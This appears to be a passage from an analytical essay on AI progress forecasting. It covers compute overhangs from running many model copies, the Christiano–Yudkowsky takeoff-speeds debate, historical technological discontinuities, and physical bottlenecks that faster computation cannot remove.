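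But even if a model takes an entire cluster to train, the same cluster can then run many copies of it. Producing a token takes about a third as many operations as training on one, so the compute that trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens could produce about 44 trillion tokens at the same utilisation. If a cluster trained the model in three months, it could then run more than 100,000 copies at once, each producing 50 tokens a second. Chips are usually less efficient at producing text than at training, so the real number would be lower, but still far more than one.

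Shulman and Sandberg's scenario, in which the first AI uses all of the largest machine's computing power, therefore fits a brain emulation better than a language model. It could still apply to a language model that reaches human level only by writing enormous amounts of intermediate reasoning for each task.

AI Impacts doubts that running many copies of a model would cause a sudden jump in ability, though it says easy copying can amplify one. Almost all software is expensive to develop and cheap to copy, yet a new audio player doesn't transform the world, because it replaces players that were only slightly worse. In the same way, 100,000 copies of a new model would replace a similar number of copies of last year's model.

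This reply holds only if the old model could do almost the same work. If the new model is the first that can do research without constant help, its 100,000 copies would give developers a large number of AI researchers at once, even if it scored only a little higher on benchmarks.

A later tenfold optimisation would create a limited overhang, much smaller than the one from ten years of unused hardware progress. Suppose an AI company already uses all its chips, and then an engineer makes its models run on a tenth of the computing power. The company can run ten times as many copies as soon as it installs the new software. But if its computing power grows 5-fold a year, it would have reached that number in 1.4 years without the optimisation.

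The consequences depend on what AI can do by then. If it still needs people to direct its research, the company will probably serve more customers or use the spare chips to train a larger model. If AI can do the research itself, the company gets ten times as many researchers. By Greenblatt's formula, this raises research input about 4-fold if the compute for experiments stays the same, and 10-fold if the optimisation also cuts the compute each experiment needs to a tenth.

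Pausing software research could also build up an overhang, because chips would keep improving. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* calculates the maximum speed of AI progress from the room left for more investment, better hardware and better software. It concludes that if powerful AI is close, pausing work on software efficiency could greatly increase this maximum, partly because developers could run more AIs as researchers from the start. This effect depends on whether the software improvements people skipped during the pause are still easy to find afterwards.

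### Jumps and neglected areas

If software can become ten times faster within a year, forecasts based on smooth trends might fail without warning. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, disagree about how likely this is. Christiano defended the view that progress will be gradual in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", which the two discussed in 2021.

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world. He predicts that the world economy will double within four years before it first doubles within a single year. When people work hard to improve something, they take each gain as soon as it is available, so progress is usually smooth. Features that nobody is trying to improve can change much more abruptly. Chimpanzees are far less capable than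 humans in many ways, but evolution did not select them for usefulness by human standards. Christiano therefore thinks the leap from chimpanzees to humans is weak evidence about AI that people deliberately design to be useful.

Yudkowsky replies that a small difference in technology can make a huge difference in results. AlphaGo added little to existing AI techniques, but it broke the trend in Go. An hour before the first nuclear reactor achieved a self-sustaining reaction, it was close to doing so, but being close had little practical value. He also asks which earlier company had 95% of Amazon's ideas and is now worth 10% as much. In hindsight, people can always point to an earlier system that resembled the breakthrough, but that system may not have given them a useful warning.

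The early GPU ports support Yudkowsky to some extent. Someone who extrapolated the speed of neural network training on CPUs in early 2009 would have missed a large gain that ordinary graphics cards already made possible.

Historical data suggest that very large jumps are uncommon. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported on 38 technological trends and measured each jump by the years of earlier progress it equalled. Ten events clearly caused jumps of more than 100 years, including the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the first nuclear weapons. Each trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump per year, or 2% over 20 years, but these jumps accounted for 14% of all progress.

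About a third of the trends had at least one of these very large jumps. People had suggested many of the trends because they suspected a jump, so the share for technology in general is probably lower. *A prior for technological discontinuities* estimates that perhaps 4 of 50 technologies would show a large and robust jump by AI Impacts' standards, and adds that even this may be too many.

By this measure, a tenfold gain in a year is often small, because fast-moving fields can have large speed-ups without departing far from their trend. If software normally improves 3-fold a year, a tenfold gain equals 2.1 years of progress, so the field ends up only 1.1 years ahead. A jump worth ten years of progress would take a factor of 59,000 at that rate, but only 29 if software normally improves 1.4-fold a year.

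Grace examined only two AI trends, and neither had a large jump. Progress in computer chess was so smooth that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet was a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, but the trend before it was very short.

Her results also partly support the idea that neglected features are more likely to jump. Product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else. For example, the Paris Gun of 1918 fired shells 25 miles high, when the previous record was about 1 mile. Grace suggests that the gun may have been feasible for some time but not worth building, since it was mainly a psychological weapon. She leaves open whether jumps become less likely as people put more effort into a trend.

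The AI speed-ups mostly fit this pattern. Gains were large for programs that few people had tuned, such as AMD's first software for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and small for well-tuned ones, such as Gemini's training code. The nanoGPT speedrun is a partial exception, because its contestants started from a reasonably good program for a well-known model.

But a neglected area can become important. Few people trained neural networks on GPUs in 2009, which is probably why such large gains were still available. GPUs later became the standard hardware for AI, and a forecaster who looked only at the most popular methods in 2009 would have overlooked them.

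The first transatlantic flight shows how gradual progress can lead to a sudden jump in speed. Aeroplanes became steadily faster, but for years they could not fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the ocean. When they could, in 1919, they crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liners. Intercontinental missiles later made a similar jump, and Grace thinks people who followed rocket development could have predicted it. By the same logic, forecasters should watch methods that improve quickly but are not yet good enough to compete.

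Faster progress can also follow a jump. Grace found sharp changes in growth rate in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a jump. In 1987, for example, a new type of superconductor raised the highest working temperature from about 30 to over 90 kelvin, and by 1988 related materials had reached about 125. The Egyptian pyramids are a counterexample, because after a rapid series of records, nobody built anything taller for almost 4,000 years. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, a sudden gain could move an arrival date by more than ln k / ln g.

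According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, even Christiano puts the probability of a fast transition at about one third. The speed-ups are a reason to take that possibility seriously, but most of the large gains came from programs that were poorly tuned to begin with. These gains are a better reason to widen a forecast's range than to move its central date by many years.

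### What faster computation does not speed up

Yudkowsky points out that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would make little difference, because most of the delay comes afterwards. He uses this to argue against expecting a gradual transition. If regulations and other obstacles prevent weaker AI from changing the economy, people may see little effect until AI becomes powerful enough to get around those obstacles. Slow steps outside the computer can therefore delay the benefits of AI without making its eventual impact more gradual.

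IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* tries to refute the case against an intelligence explosion. It quotes Sandberg's list of factors that might limit how fast intelligence can improve itself, including investment, economic growth, software complexity and the need to gather information through experiments. Making a program ten times faster mainly reduces the need for hardware, which is only one item on the list.

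*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) assumes that brain emulation needs enough computing power, a way to scan a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. Sandberg drew random dates for all three in 100,000 simulated futures and took the latest of the three dates in each as the arrival of emulation. If emulation arrives at all, the model gives a 50% chance that it arrives before 2064.

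The bottleneck depends heavily on which historical data one uses to project computing power:

| Last requirement to arrive | Share with Koh and Magee's data | Share with Nordhaus's data |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 56% | 32% |
| Scanning | 8% | 17% |
| Neuroscience | 35% | 51% |

A tenfold faster simulator would bring emulation closer only if computing power were the last requirement to be met, and only up to the point where another requirement became the bottleneck. Otherwise, it would let people run ten times as many emulations as soon as the first one worked.

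This surplus could be enormous. Sandberg models how many emulations one could run for a million dollars when the technology arrives. If computing power is the last requirement to be met, the number is at most one, because developers build the first emulation as soon as they can afford it. If scanning or neuroscience is last, the model can produce numbers in the billions or far higher, though most results are much lower. Sandberg is unsure how much weight the extreme cases deserve and says the model mainly combines his own guesses.

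The bottleneck also affects how much warning people would get. If computing power is the last requirement to be met, researchers will probably emulate smaller animals first and know that a human emulation requires only more hardware. If neuroscience is last, a breakthrough could follow a long period in which the field seemed to be making no progress. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* identifies data as the bottleneck, which makes the second outcome more likely. Faster computers can help trace neurons in images, but laboratories still have to prepare and scan the tissue and observe how living neurons change over time.

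AI research is less constrained because most of its experiments are computations. If training code becomes ten times faster, researchers can finish the same experiment in a tenth of the time. But they often run a larger experiment instead and wait just as long for the result.

Some of the work also happens outside the computer. In a made-up project, training takes six weeks, collecting examples from human experts takes four, and testing the model with users takes two. Making training ten times faster shortens the project from 12 weeks to 6.6, and even instant training would leave six weeks. Developers can reduce the delay by collecting data for the next model while the current one trains. They can also replace some human examples with text from other models, although this doesn't help when they need information that no model has.

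Physical tests are harder to replace. A simulated robot can practise thousands of movements at once, but if the simulator gets friction or contact forces wrong, engineers only find out by trying the movements on a real robot. When AI is trained to run a business or develop drugs, it may take weeks or years to see whether a decision was good. In programming and mathematics, a computer can often check the result within seconds, so faster computation should speed up AI progress much more in those fields.
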